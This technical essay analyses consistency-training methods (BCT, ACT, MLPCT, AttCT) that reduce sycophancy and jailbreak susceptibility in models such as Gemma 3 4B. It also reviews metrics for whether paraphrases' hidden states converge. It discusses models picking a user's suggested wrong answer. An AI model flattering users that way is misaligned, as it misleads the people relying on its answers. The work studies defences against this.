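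BCT worked on this model for one team and failed for the other, and to find out why, we first have to put their scores on the same scale. The untrained Gemma 3 4B of Irpan and colleagues picked the suggested answer 37.9% of the time, but some of those picks were ordinary mistakes. The model got 34.1% of the plain questions wrong, so if its mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would have picked the suggested one about 11% of the time anyway. Subtracting that leaves a bias rate of roughly 0.27. The same estimate is about 0.15 after BCT and 0.16 after ACT, so each method removed a little over 40% of the bias. In the runs of Gautam and colleagues, BCT removed none of the bias on MMLU and ACT removed practically all of it.

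The training settings are the most likely cause of the BCT result. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step, and the best value can differ a lot between losses. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method and reported the best run. Gautam and colleagues list a single learning rate of 0.000003 for their sweeps of MLPCT and AttCT, with adapters of rank 8 and one pass through 4,000 prompts. They do not state the rate for BCT on sycophancy, but they may well have used the same one, which is very low for adapters of this kind. They used a rate of 0.0002, about 67 times higher, and three passes through the data in their experiments on persona attacks, where facts about a historical villain lead the model to speak as that person. In those experiments, with 32 such facts in the prompt, BCT reduced the share of answers in which the model took on a harmful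 persona from 93% to 0%.

A result from their MLPCT sweep also suggests that the strength of the training can matter as much as its target. Cosine distance cut the bias rate by 87%. Squared distance between feature vectors that had first been rescaled to length 1 cut it by only 33%. Gautam and colleagues explain the gap by the loss of information about magnitude, but cosine distance discards magnitude too. For two vectors *u* and *v* of length 1,

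‖*u* − *v*‖² = 2(1 − cos(*u*, *v*)),

so the two losses agree up to a constant factor and have the same minimum. If the rescaling was done separately for each token, the gap most likely comes from that factor. Averaging the squares over the thousands of coordinates in a feature vector, for example, would make the loss thousands of times smaller, and a short training run might then not get very far.

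An undertrained BCT copy would not explain why ACT removed nearly all the bias for one team and less than half for the other. The prompts must also have differed. The bias rate cannot exceed the share of suggested answers that the model picks, so on Irpan and colleagues' prompts it was at most 0.379 before training, whereas Gautam and colleagues started from 0.520. Irpan and colleagues also selected their runs for both accuracy and resistance to suggestions, which could have favoured milder training. Training Gemma-3-4B with BCT again at several higher learning rates, with everything else unchanged, would be the direct way to settle whether the BCT copy was undertrained.

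### How to match the copies

Before looking at any hidden states, the experimenter should choose a measure of consistency and the largest difference that will count as equal. The measure can be the bias rate for wrapped prompts and, for paraphrases, the share of pairs that get different answers. The models' accuracy has to match too, because otherwise a model that answers yes to everything would count as perfectly consistent.

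Each loss then needs its own sweep of learning rates, with copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. This usually makes a match possible even when one method is weaker. If BCT cannot get Qwen3-4B below a bias rate of 0.242, the right comparison is an ACT copy saved when its own rate fell to 0.242, not the fully trained ACT model. On jailbreaks, BCT is the method that needs a weaker version. Some of the BCT runs of Irpan and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Flash gave milder protection with fewer needless refusals, and one of these would be a fairer comparison with ACT than the run they selected. Matching at two or three levels is better than matching at one, because it shows whether the hidden states of equivalent prompts move closer together as the answers become more consistent.

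Some pairs of models have attack success rates close enough to compare without adjustment. In Shah and colleagues' tests, fixed attacks succeeded against Gemma-4-E4B 11.2% of the time after ACT and 14.3% after BCT, a difference well within the margin of error. Their two copies of Qwen3-1.7B are not comparable, even though they were trained on the same example pairs, because the attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against one and 51.0% against the other.

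One benchmark may not be enough to establish a match. Gautam and colleagues found that BCT lowered Gemma-3-27B's bias rate on MMLU only from 0.451 to 0.413. On a different sycophancy test, where 50% means no sycophancy, BCT took the same model from 91.7% to 46.2%, the largest change of any copy, while ACT left it at 81.0%. A match should therefore hold on the kind of prompt whose hidden states the experimenter will measure.

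Two copies with the same overall rate may also have become consistent on different prompts. The safest approach is to compare their hidden states on two sets of prompts, the full test set and the prompts that both copies now answer consistently but the untrained model did not. The smaller set excludes prompts that either copy still answers inconsistently, but it may also favour prompts that were easy to correct. If equivalent prompts are further apart in the BCT copy than in the ACT copy on both sets, a difference in how well the two were trained is unlikely to be the reason.

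## Measuring whether hidden states have moved together

An experimenter has to choose a measure of distance to compare how far apart equivalent prompts are in two copies of a model. The common measures can give opposite results for the same hidden states, because each ignores some kinds of change.

### Squared distance and cosine similarity

The simplest measure is the squared distance between two hidden states *u* and *v*, which the ACT loss uses:

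‖*u* − *v*‖² = Σᵢ (*u*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)²

The squared distance between two hidden states depends on how long the vectors are. If training makes every hidden state 10% longer and changes nothing else, every squared distance rises by 21%.

Vectors in the residual stream also tend to get longer with depth, because the stream is a running sum, so the average squared distance over all layers mostly reflects the last ones. Suppose training lowers the squared distance between two prompts from 1 to 0.1 in a middle layer and raises it from 100 to 105 in a late one. The average rises from 50.5 to 52.55, even though the prompts have moved much closer together in the middle layer. Gautam and colleagues had a similar problem when comparing candidate losses for their attention-matching method. A loss based on the distance between the attention blocks' output vectors was the least stable and grew exponentially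 in the later layers. A few unusually large coordinates can also dominate the distance within a single layer. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation over many prompts reduces that effect.

Cosine similarity ignores length and compares only direction:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Comparisons of hidden states can reasonably ignore length because, in models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen, each block rescales the hidden state to a standard size before using it. The overall length therefore has little effect on what the block computes.

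However, cosine similarity is sensitive to anything that all hidden states have in common. The states (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If training adds (9, 0) to every hidden state, these two become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.98 even though the distance between them is still 2. Subtracting the average hidden state over many prompts before computing the cosine removes this problem.

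### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of hidden states at once. The experimenter puts the hidden states of *n* questions in one wording into the rows of a matrix *X*, puts those of the same questions in another wording into the rows of *Y*, and subtracts the average of each column. The linear version of the measure is

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

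where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when the questions have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both wordings.

CKA is popular for comparing different networks. Because their coordinates don't correspond to each other, it has to ignore shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling of either set of hidden states. But an experimenter comparing two prompts in one model may want to detect a shift. If a user's wrong opinion adds the same vector to the hidden state of every question, the CKA between clean and wrapped prompts is exactly 1, however long that vector is. Training could remove the vector completely without changing the CKA. A high CKA combined with a large distance does suggest that the cue mostly adds a fixed offset, which a single shared correction could cancel.

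CKA also comes out high when there are few prompts. If *X* and *Y* contain unrelated random numbers, with *n* prompts and *d* coordinates per hidden state, their CKA is roughly 1/(1 + *n*/*d*). Gautam and colleagues used 300 prompts to study the internals of Gemma-3-4B, whose hidden states have 2,560 coordinates. Unrelated random vectors would have a CKA of about 0.90 at that size. Real hidden states vary in fewer directions, which lowers this baseline. An experimenter can estimate the baseline by pairing each question in *X* with a different question in *Y*, or use a version of CKA that corrects for the bias.

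### Distance relative to unrelated prompts

Suppose the average distance between paraphrases falls from 0.20 to 0.10 during training. This looks like convergence. But if the distance between unrelated questions falls from 0.80 to 0.40 at the same time, nothing has converged. All the hidden states have moved closer together, and paraphrases are still a quarter as far apart as unrelated questions. The measure that shows this is a ratio:

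relative distance = average distance between equivalent prompts / average distance between unrelated prompts

In this example it is 0.25 before and after training. If the unrelated questions had stayed 0.80 apart, it would have fallen to 0.125, which would be real convergence.

Paraphrases can converge relative to unrelated questions even when the raw distance between them rises. If the distance between paraphrases goes from 0.20 to 0.30 while the distance between unrelated questions goes from 0.80 to 2.40, the relative distance falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

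The table shows how the four measures respond to some simple changes. The entries apply when the cosine is computed without subtracting the average and each unrelated pair consists of two questions in the same wording.

| Change during training | Squared distance | Cosine | CKA | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hidden state doubles in length | Quadruples | Same | Same | Same |
| Every hidden state gains the same extra vector | Same | Changes, and rises if the vector is long | Same | Same |
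| All states for one wording move away from the other wording by one fixed vector | Rises | Usually falls | Same | Rises |
| The distance between equivalent prompts halves, and unrelated prompts stay where they are relative to each other | Falls to a quarter | Usually rises | Usually rises, but stays the same if the wordings differ by a fixed vector | Halves |

Relative distance is the best of these for detecting convergence, but it depends on the choice of unrelated prompts. For "Is there pleural effusion?", a question about poetry is too easy a comparison, because that question and its paraphrase would be much closer to each other than to the poetry question in almost any model. "Is there a rib fracture?" is better, because it has the same form and concerns the same X-ray. Some comparison questions should also have the same answer as the original, because training might bring together the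 hidden states of all questions whose answer is yes, including the paraphrases. In that case, the distance between unrelated yes-questions would fall too.

The last prompt token is the natural place to compute the ratio, because two different questions usually share only the closing tokens of the chat template. ACT also compares clean and wrapped prompts at the words of the question itself, but those words have no obvious counterpart in an unrelated question.

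An experimenter should report the two averages as well as the ratio, because a model that has pulled all questions so close together that it can barely distinguish them may still have a relative distance of 0.25. To estimate uncertainty, the experimenter should resample whole questions instead of pairs, since each question appears in many pairs.

### What happened to the distances during training

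Irpan and colleagues tracked activation distance to test whether ACT is "just BCT in disguise". If training on outputs (BCT) and training on activations (ACT) changed the weights in similar ways, BCT should lower ACT's loss by bringing the activations of clean and wrapped prompts closer together, and ACT should lower BCT's loss, the cross-entropy on the target replies.

"Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks" reports that when Gemma 3 4B was trained against sycophancy, the activation distance rose during bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), and activation consistency training (ACT) did not meaningfully lower the cross-entropy. It concludes that the two methods work differently, even though both reduce sycophancy.

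The ACT result also shows that a loss can be a poor guide to behaviour. ACT made this model resist wrong suggestions about as well as BCT did, but barely changed BCT's loss. One likely reason is that the cross-entropy covers every token of the reply, while the answer may depend on just one. If a reply has 100 tokens and training raises the probability of the correct option letter from 10% to 90%, the summed loss falls by ln 9, or about 2.2. That is only 0.022 per token, which could be almost invisible on a plot of the average loss even though the answer has changed.

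Gautam and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same model, training separate copies with BCT, ACT, MLPCT and AttCT on the same sycophancy data, using two random seeds. At every step of every run, they computed all four losses from the same forward passes. The loss curves looked very similar for both seeds. They warn that only the shapes of the curves are meaningful, not the values on the vertical axis, because each loss has its own scale.

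The three activation-level methods consistently lowered one another's losses, while BCT mainly lowered its own loss, cross-entropy. The activation-level methods also lowered cross-entropy somewhat, but less than BCT did.

Gautam and colleagues describe this as a replication of the earlier figure, and it supports the main conclusion that BCT and ACT change the model differently. But they write only that BCT did not reduce the activation-level losses the way the other methods did, not that it pushed the activations further apart. The evidence for that increase therefore comes mainly from the experiment by Irpan and colleagues. Both experiments used the same 4-billion-parameter model and the same kind of wrapped prompt.

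The BCT run in Gautam and colleagues' loss experiment may also have been as weak as the one in their main results, which barely changed this model's bias rate. The fall in cross-entropy doesn't rule this out, because the model may have learned the style and format of the target replies, which account for most of their tokens, and still picked the suggested answer.

### How drift can look like separation

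The ACT loss takes its clean states from the *untrained* model, so it can change for two reasons. The two prompts' hidden states may move relative to each other inside the trained model, or both may move away from where they were in the untrained model.

Suppose a model's hidden states have only two coordinates. Before training, the clean prompt is at (1, 0) and the wrapped prompt is at (1, 1), so the squared distance between them is 1. After training, the clean prompt is at (3, 0) and the wrapped prompt is at (3, 0.5), so the squared distance has fallen to 0.25. But the ACT loss compares the wrapped prompt's new state with the clean prompt's old state, (1, 0), so it has risen from 1 to 2² + 0.5² = 4.25.

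The general relation is simple. Let *c*₀ be the clean state in the untrained model, and let *c* and *w* be the clean and wrapped states in the trained one. Then *w* − *c*₀ is the sum of *w* − *c*, the gap inside the trained model, and *c* − *c*₀, the drift of the clean prompt. Squaring gives

‖*w* − *c*₀‖² = ‖*w* − *c*‖² + ‖*c* − *c*₀‖² + 2(*w* − *c*)·(*c* − *c*₀).

In the example, the three terms are 0.25, 4 and 0. Nearly all of the loss comes from drift.

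The error can also go the other way. If the same training had put the clean prompt at (1, −1) and the wrapped prompt at (1, 0.5), the ACT loss would have fallen from 1 to 0.25, while the squared gap between the two prompts inside the model would have grown from 1 to 2.25.

Most fine-tuning will probably raise the ACT loss. Hidden states in Gemma 3 4B have 2,560 coordinates, and in that many dimensions two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. If fine-tuning moves the wrapped prompt's hidden state in a direction unrelated to the cue, the loss therefore rises by about the squared length of that movement. The clean prompt ends in the same tokens and passes through the same changed weights, so its hidden state probably moves in much the same way. The gap between the two prompts' hidden states would then hardly change, even as the ACT loss rose.

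Plotting the same loss for the control copy trained on ordinary instructions would test this explanation. If the control's loss rose as much as the loss did under BCT, generic drift could explain the result. Neither loss-tracking experiment includes such a curve.

### Which distance the published curves show

Whether this problem affects the published results depends on which clean state the experimenters used as the reference, which Irpan and colleagues do not state explicitly. They introduce the experiment by asking whether training on outputs brings the activations of a prompt pair closer together, which would most naturally refer to the gap inside the trained model. But the figure, according to its caption, plots how much ACT reduces the BCT loss "and vice versa". The quantity plotted for BCT would then be the ACT loss, which uses the untrained model's clean states. This reading also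 fits the plot, which shows BCT's curve beside the curve for ACT's own training, because the two curves are comparable only if they show the same quantity.

Irpan and colleagues say in their post that they measured the distance across the prompt tokens that both versions share. If the curve shows the ACT loss, it also averages over every layer, without correcting for the larger norms of hidden states in later layers.

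Gautam and colleagues are more explicit about MLPCT and AttCT, for which they run the clean prompt with the adapter off and the wrapped prompt with it on. They don't run the clean prompt through the trained model, so these passes can't be used to measure the gap between the two prompts inside it. The ACT curve presumably has the same reference, because they computed all the losses from the same passes. The curves cover all layers. Their post describes the ACT loss only as a distance between hidden states, but they have released their code, so anyone who wants to rely on that curve can check.

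The untrained reference is therefore the more likely one in both experiments. If it was used, the rise found by Irpan and colleagues means that BCT moved the wrapped prompts' hidden states further, on average, from the untrained model's states for the clean prompts. This rules out one explanation of BCT's success, that the trained model processes the wrapped prompt just as the untrained model processed the clean one. Early merging is still possible, because both prompts' hidden states could have moved to a new place and met there, as in the two-coordinate example. Either kind of correction is also still possible.

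If the reference was instead the trained model's own clean states, the same curve would be much stronger evidence against early merging, at least for this cue and this model. It would mean that clean and wrapped prompts moved apart inside the model while its answers to them became more alike. The curve still would not settle the question. It has no comparison with unrelated prompts, so general growth in the length of the hidden states could have raised all the distances together. A large rise in the last few layers could also have hidden a fall in the middle layers.

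Both readings support Irpan and colleagues' conclusion that BCT and ACT update the model differently. The further claim that BCT keeps equivalent prompts apart, or drives them apart, requires that the second reading be correct and that the distance between unrelated prompts remain stable.

### Why the activation-level losses fall together

Gautam and colleagues' other main result is that the three activation-level methods lower one another's losses. This follows partly from the network's architecture. Because the MLP weights are frozen, if training makes the hidden states entering an MLP block match the stored ones, the features inside the block will match too. Attention works similarly, because the shared tokens' hidden states differ from the clean ones only through what attention brings in from the cue. If those tokens stop attending to the cue and otherwise attend as before, they receive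 nearly the same information as in the clean prompt, and their later hidden states move back towards the clean ones.

Training can therefore lower all three losses through the same shortcut, which is to make the model ignore the cue. ACT, MLPCT and AttCT also penalise departures from the untrained model's activations, whereas BCT does not. This difference, rather than how far apart the trained model keeps the two prompts, may explain some of the contrast between BCT and the other methods.

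Paraphrases offer no such shortcut. It is not known whether the three losses would still fall together on them, and these experiments do not test this.

### How to measure drift and convergence separately

To measure whether hidden states have moved together, an experimenter can run both prompts in each pair through the untrained and the trained model, recording four hidden states per pair. With LoRA, switching off the adapter recovers the untrained model, so there is no need to load a second copy of the weights. These passes don't need gradients, so they take little enough compute to repeat on a few hundred held-out questions throughout training.

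With *w*₀ as the untrained model's wrapped state, the new gap is the old gap plus the difference between the two prompts' movements:

*w* − *c* = (*w*₀ − *c*₀) + [(*w* − *w*₀) − (*c* − *c*₀)]

If training shifts the hidden states for both prompts in the same way, the gap between them stays the same. The correction directions that Gautam and colleagues study are average shifts from the untrained to the trained model on identical prompts, so they describe how the states moved, not how the gap between prompts changed. Comparing the average shift on clean prompts with the average shift on wrapped prompts would show how the average gap changed, but would miss changes that vary between questions and cancel out in the average.

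If someone has recorded only the ACT loss, measuring the clean prompt's drift afterwards may be enough to interpret it. By the triangle inequality, the gap inside the trained model is at least the distance from *w* to *c*₀ minus the clean prompt's drift. In the example, the distance from *w* to *c*₀ rose from 1 to √4.25, or about 2.06. If the clean prompt had drifted by only 0.5, the gap would be at least 1.56, so the prompts would have moved apart. With the actual drift of 2, the gap could be anything from 0.06 to 4.06, so the rise alone doesn't show whether the prompts converged. This calculation has to use individual prompt pairs in a single layer, because averages over many layers can hide opposite changes.

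The main result should be the relative distance at each layer, for the untrained model and every trained copy. The ACT copy serves as a check on the measure. If its relative distance on wrapped prompts does not fall even though its loss did, either the measure misses the change or the low loss does not reflect convergence. BCT has made the hidden states converge if the relative distance falls clearly further in the BCT copy than in the copy trained on ordinary instructions, at matched accuracy. If the relative distance does not change while the answers become consistent, the model has probably learned a correction instead.

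The same procedure works for paraphrases. The gap inside the trained model is the same whichever wording the experimenter treats as clean, whereas the ACT loss depends on that choice.

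## What has been measured on paraphrases

Two studies compare the hidden states of true paraphrases in models with and without training that scores only the output. In both, paraphrases were usually closer together in the last layer after this training. But the models and tasks with the largest gains in closeness were not the ones with the largest gains in consistency, and the limited evidence from earlier layers does not suggest that paraphrases converge there.

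### How close paraphrases are to begin with

Much of the older work uses ParaRel, a collection of factual statements, each worded in several ways, that Elazar and colleagues wrote by hand in 2021. It covers 38 relations from the Wikidata database. For place of birth, for example, it includes "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y".

Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, used ParaRel and two other collections to study LLaMA-7b, an early open model from Meta. They took the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each text and computed the average cosine similarity between paraphrases minus the average between non-paraphrases, which we call the similarity gap. In the original LLaMA, the gap was 0.474 on ParaRel, 0.140 on TaPaCo (everyday sentences) and only 0.010 on MRPC.

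The choice of non-paraphrases probably explains much of this range. For ParaRel and TaPaCo, the non-paraphrases were random examples, whereas MRPC includes pairs of sentences that look alike but differ in meaning. LLaMA's last layer easily separates paraphrases from random sentences but barely separates them from similar-looking ones. The ParaRel figure may also be high because two wordings of the same fact share a name, while two random facts usually don't.

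In a second comparison, averaged over LLaMA and its fine-tuned versions, Fierro and colleagues paired ParaRel statements that had the same relation but different subjects, answers, wordings and final tokens. The similarity of these pairs fell until about layer 3 and then stayed roughly level, while the similarity of pairs with different relations kept falling until layer 9. So within the first third of the network, the hidden states already carry some information about the relation that does not depend on the exact wording.

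In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) report a newer test on models without consistency training. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,920 short stories and asked about each story's topic or its emotion. Changing the question moves the hidden state at the last prompt token. They fitted maps to predict this movement, using three rewordings of the emotion question, and tested each map on the original wording with stories it had not seen. If a map fitted on a rewording works as well as one fitted on the original, the two wordings must have much the same effect on the hidden state.

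The simplest map adds the same average shift to every state. Let *m* be the average state for the original emotion question and *m*′ the average for a rewording. It follows from their scoring formula that fitting this map on the rewording lowers the score by about

‖*m* − *m*′‖² / average of ‖*h*(emotion) − *h*(topic)‖².

This is close to the square of the relative distance, because it compares the effect of rewording a question with the effect of asking a different one. If the two wordings were half as far apart as the two questions, the score would drop by 0.25. In Llama, the rewordings' scores stayed close to the reference in all but the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model that answered questions about the style of images, they were close to it mainly in the deeper layers.

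The exception in Llama's earliest layers may not mean much. Across the six models Cheng and Kriegeskorte studied, asking a different question changed the early hidden states by at most about 1% of their squared length, so even a tiny effect of wording would look large in comparison. The test could also miss a rewording that changes the answer for only a few stories, since each map has to fit all the stories at once. Still, the result means paraphrases can be close together before any consistency training.

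### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning turns a raw language model into an assistant by training it on requests and good replies. The loss is computed only on the replies. Because the requests word similar tasks in many ways, this training might also make a model more consistent, although it never pairs two wordings and trains the model to give both the same answer.

Fierro and colleagues compared the original LLaMA with ten versions, each tuned on a different set of instructions. The table's last column gives the share of ParaRel paraphrases for which the model's top prediction was the same.

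| Instruction data | Similarity gap, MRPC | Similarity gap, TaPaCo | Similarity gap, ParaRel | Consistency on ParaRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaMA) | 0.010 | 0.140 | 0.474 | 81.9% |
| Baize | 0.028 | 0.233 | 0.583 | 83.8% |
| CoT | 0.035 | 0.235 | 0.615 | 81.9% |
| Dolly | 0.038 | 0.198 | 0.604 | 83.0% |
| Flan v2 | 0.035 | 0.250 | 0.603 | 82.3% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 0.020 | 0.140 | 0.585 | 84.5% |
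| OASST1 | 0.023 | 0.174 | 0.553 | 80.5% |
| ShareGPT | 0.014 | 0.108 | 0.513 | 83.8% |
| SNI | 0.045 | 0.308 | 0.629 | 84.1% |
| Stanford Alpaca | 0.032 | 0.226 | 0.591 | 84.5% |
| Unnatural Instructions | 0.032 | 0.186 | 0.592 | 84.8% |

On MRPC and ParaRel, the gap widened in all ten versions. On TaPaCo, it widened in eight, stayed the same with GPT4-Alpaca and narrowed with ShareGPT. Fierro and colleagues nevertheless write that the gap grew on every dataset.

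The gap between the average cosines of paraphrases and unrelated texts can widen without paraphrases converging, because a vector shared by all hidden states affects every cosine. Suppose all states have length 1, paraphrases have a cosine of 0.8 and unrelated texts have a cosine of 0.6. Adding a shared vector of length 1, at right angles to all of them, raises the cosines to 0.9 and 0.8 and halves the gap from 0.2 to 0.1. Instruction tuning could have widened the gap by shrinking a shared component, without moving any paraphrases closer together. The ratio of the two cosine distances (1 minus each cosine) stays at 0.5 in this example, but calculating it requires both averages, and the table of results gives only their difference.

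Some of the difference in the gap could also come from the prompts. The original LLaMA does not follow instructions, so Fierro and colleagues gave it different prompts than they gave the tuned versions.

The gap also correlated only weakly with consistency across the ten tuned versions (about 0.1), though with so few models and such similar consistency scores, the true relationship could be moderate. CoT had the second-widest gap on ParaRel but the same consistency as the original model. ShareGPT had the narrowest gap of the ten and was more consistent than four of the others.

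Fierro and colleagues then compared the gap layer by layer. In layers 3 to 8, where they had found that the model works out the relation, the tuned versions had about the same average gap as the original. They conclude there is no evidence that tuning improved the representation of the relation. If instruction tuning had made different wordings merge early, the merging should have shown up in these layers.

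Fierro and colleagues checked how often the output of an attention block at the last token, converted directly into a token, was already the model's final answer. Among the tuned versions, this rate did correlate with consistency, at 0.65 to 0.92 in layers 13 to 21. These are middle layers, since LLaMA-7b has 32, so the correlation fits a change in how the middle layers retrieve the answer better than it fits early merging. The original LLaMA is an exception, with one of the highest rates but less consistency than most of the tuned versions. Fierro and colleagues attribute this to another step, the recall of facts related to the subject, where the original model recalled fewer than any tuned version.

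Fine-tuning on a task doesn't reliably make a model more consistent on paraphrases. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of reasoning problems and found that consistency rose sharply with pretraining but not with fine-tuning. They count a pair of paraphrases as consistent if the model gets both right or both wrong, so a model with 80% accuracy scores at least 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, even if it is equally likely to err on every problem. A gain in consistency can therefore come from a gain in accuracy, which is another reason to match the models on both.

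Instruction tuning widened the similarity gap in most cases, although it did not target consistency. It is therefore more useful as a control than as a test of consistency training.

### Training on the majority answer

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Flip-Flop Consistency*. They trained models to answer reworded prompts alike and then looked at the hidden states. They used 11 classification datasets, with 4 to 15 prompt templates for each. The templates change the wording of the task but not its content. In RTE, for instance, every template presents the same two sentences and asks, in different words, whether the second follows from the first.

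The training works as follows for each question:

1. The model answers the question with every template. If more than half of the templates lead to the same answer, that answer becomes the target. Otherwise the question is skipped. No correct labels are involved.
2. A loss called consensus cross-entropy (CCE) raises the probability of the target answer with every template.
3. A second loss takes the templates with which the model gives the target most confidently, and pulls the predictions for the remaining templates towards their average.

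Hejabi and colleagues call the third step "representation alignment", which sounds like activation-level training. But the formula compares only predicted probabilities:

alignment loss = *w* × average over the remaining templates *s* of KL(*q*ₛ ‖ *q̄*)

Here *q*ₛ is the model's prediction over the whole vocabulary at the answer tokens, *q̄* is the average prediction for the confident templates, and *w* is a weight. A similar term brings the predictions for the confident templates closer to one another. No term involves a hidden state, so the method is output-level consistency training.

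Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with both CCE and the alignment loss raised the probability that two randomly chosen templates lead to the same answer by an average of 11.62 percentage points. CCE alone raised it by 11.68 points, so the alignment loss did not improve average agreement, though it slightly improved the F1 score, a measure of accuracy. Swarm distillation, an earlier method that uses each template's prediction as a target for the others, lowered agreement by 0.38 points.

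Hejabi and colleagues compared the last layer's hidden states across prompt templates, just before the first answer token. After training, the average cosine similarity between templates was higher on 10 of the 11 datasets, rising from 0.88 to 0.92 overall. They conclude that the training makes the internal states for equivalent prompts more similar, rather than only making the outputs agree.

They also published figures that allow a rough comparison with other questions. They averaged each question's states over its templates and measured how far these averages lie from the centre of all questions with the same correct label. The table lists this measure as the spread of questions. The distance between templates is 1 minus their cosine similarity.

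| Dataset | Agreement | Distance between templates | Spread of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1 | 52.3% → 78.9% | 0.121 → 0.103 | 0.017 → 0.014 |
| ANLI R2 | 52.8% → 67.6% | 0.121 → 0.105 | 0.018 → 0.013 |
| ANLI R3 | 52.8% → 68.7% | 0.116 → 0.113 | 0.022 → 0.014 |
| CB | 46.7% → 50.3% | 0.105 → 0.126 | 0.014 → 0.010 |
| RTE | 85.1% → 93.4% | 0.053 → 0.012 | 0.022 → 0.018 |
| COPA | 81.5% → 90.7% | 0.119 → 0.043 | 0.032 → 0.063 |
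| HellaSwag | 50.9% → 77.0% | 0.127 → 0.071 | 0.022 → 0.057 |
| StoryCloze | 85.2% → 97.3% | 0.067 → 0.015 | 0.032 → 0.081 |
| WSC | 74.3% → 75.2% | 0.125 → 0.101 | 0.012 → 0.012 |
| WinoGrande | 68.9% → 77.3% | 0.195 → 0.025 | 0.037 → 0.077 |
| WiC | 85.0% → 87.0% | 0.149 → 0.141 | 0.005 → 0.005 |

On RTE, COPA, HellaSwag, StoryCloze and WinoGrande, the templates clearly converged in the last layer. On WinoGrande, the distance between them fell by almost 90%, while different questions moved further apart.

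On the three ANLI datasets, by contrast, the distance between templates fell by only 3–15%, while the spread among questions with the same label fell by 18–36%. The templates therefore did not converge relative to that spread. Yet ANLI R1 had the largest gain in agreement of all 11 datasets. Across all the datasets, the correlation between the gain in agreement and the gain in similarity is about 0.04.

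Differences in the next token may explain the pattern. In WinoGrande, the answer is one of two nouns from the sentence. The correct next token is the same noun in all templates for a question, but different questions have different nouns. In ANLI, every question has one of the same three labels, but templates can use different words for them, for example "Yes" in one and "True" in another. Two templates with the same answer can therefore have different correct next tokens, and so different last-layer states. This explanation is an inference from the tasks, and could be tested by comparing only templates that use the same answer words.

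If that is right, these distances mostly reflect which word comes next, not how the model processed the question. They also can't distinguish early merging from a later correction, because Hejabi and colleagues measured only the last layer, and either could bring the states together by then.

They also measured the hidden states only for the full method, not for CCE alone. This matters because CCE is the part most like BCT. The alignment loss matches predictions over the whole vocabulary, which constrains the last-layer states more tightly than CCE does, so CCE alone might produce the same agreement with less convergence.

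The measurements cover one small model and only the templates used in training. In separate runs, Hejabi and colleagues trained on some of the templates for ANLI and RTE and tested on others, and answer agreement generally rose on the new templates too. Measuring hidden states on the new templates would show whether the convergence also carries over to new wordings.

### Output-only baselines in other work

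Methods that train on hidden states often use a model trained only on outputs as their baseline, and the distances between paraphrases' hidden states in that model would be useful here. One such method, contrastive instruction tuning (Yan and colleagues, 2024), pulls together the hidden states of paraphrased instructions that have the same input and answer, and pushes apart those of the same instruction with different inputs and answers. Hejabi and colleagues summarise the result: accuracy on altered instructions that were not in the training data was on average 2.5% higher than with continued instruction tuning.

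The baseline, continued instruction tuning, trains only on outputs, so the gain in accuracy over it shows that training on hidden states added something that training on outputs had not. But the gain doesn't show how far apart the paraphrases' hidden states were in the baseline model. They may have stayed apart, or they may have converged while the model still made mistakes for other reasons.

Models trained on outputs alone can become much more consistent on paraphrased questions. In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) prompted a capable model in steps to reword questions, answer each version and choose the best answer from a list. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct on the resulting pairs, which made both models more than twice as consistent.

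These models would suit the distance measurements because Raj and colleagues trained with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Comparing the two would show whether convergence depends on changing all the weights. The study would need a control model trained on the same answers without the paraphrases, because the answers can come from a stronger model and may teach new facts as well as consistency.

### Different solutions to the same problem

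Reinforcement learning raises a closely related question, which is whether different texts with the same answer lead to similar hidden states. A model writes a different text each time it solves the same maths problem, and the training may reward only the final answer.

*Right Makes Might* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared last-layer activations in Qwen3 models just before the marker that encloses the final answer. Correct solutions to the same problem had an average cosine similarity of about 0.84. In the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, correct solutions were also more similar to each other than to wrong ones. The same marker follows both correct and wrong solutions, so the upcoming token can't be the only reason for this difference.

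In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues added a loss, Hidden-Align, that pulls the hidden states of correct solutions together. The baseline used DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards correct answers but does not use hidden states. They tracked the same similarity in both runs. In the baseline, the hidden states of correct solutions first moved closer together, though less than with Hidden-Align. Around steps 400 to 500 they moved apart sharply, while the run with Hidden-Align stayed stable.

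The early part of the baseline run shows that a reward based only on outputs can bring hidden states closer together. The later part is harder to interpret. Accuracy on the test problems had peaked around steps 160 to 200 and was already declining, so the separation may be a result of training for too long. The set of correct solutions also changes as the model learns, and a model that starts to solve harder problems may do so in more varied ways. Distances between paraphrases are therefore best measured throughout training, because in this run a single measurement at step 300 could have led to the opposite conclusion from one at step 500.

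Wang and colleagues also tried aligning the logits instead of the hidden states. Only one matrix lies between the two, but the results differed. On four sets of competition problems, the baseline averaged 41.7%, aligning the logits gave 42.6%, and aligning the hidden states gave 49.7%. They conclude that aligning hidden states is not the same as aligning outputs.

The weight of the loss could also explain much of this difference. Wang and colleagues tried several weights for aligning hidden states, and only 0.001 worked well. A weight of 0.0005 gave 43.8%, and 0.005 gave 40.4%. They also used 0.001 for the logits, although the similarity of logits can have a very different scale. Aligning the logits might have worked better with a separately tuned weight.

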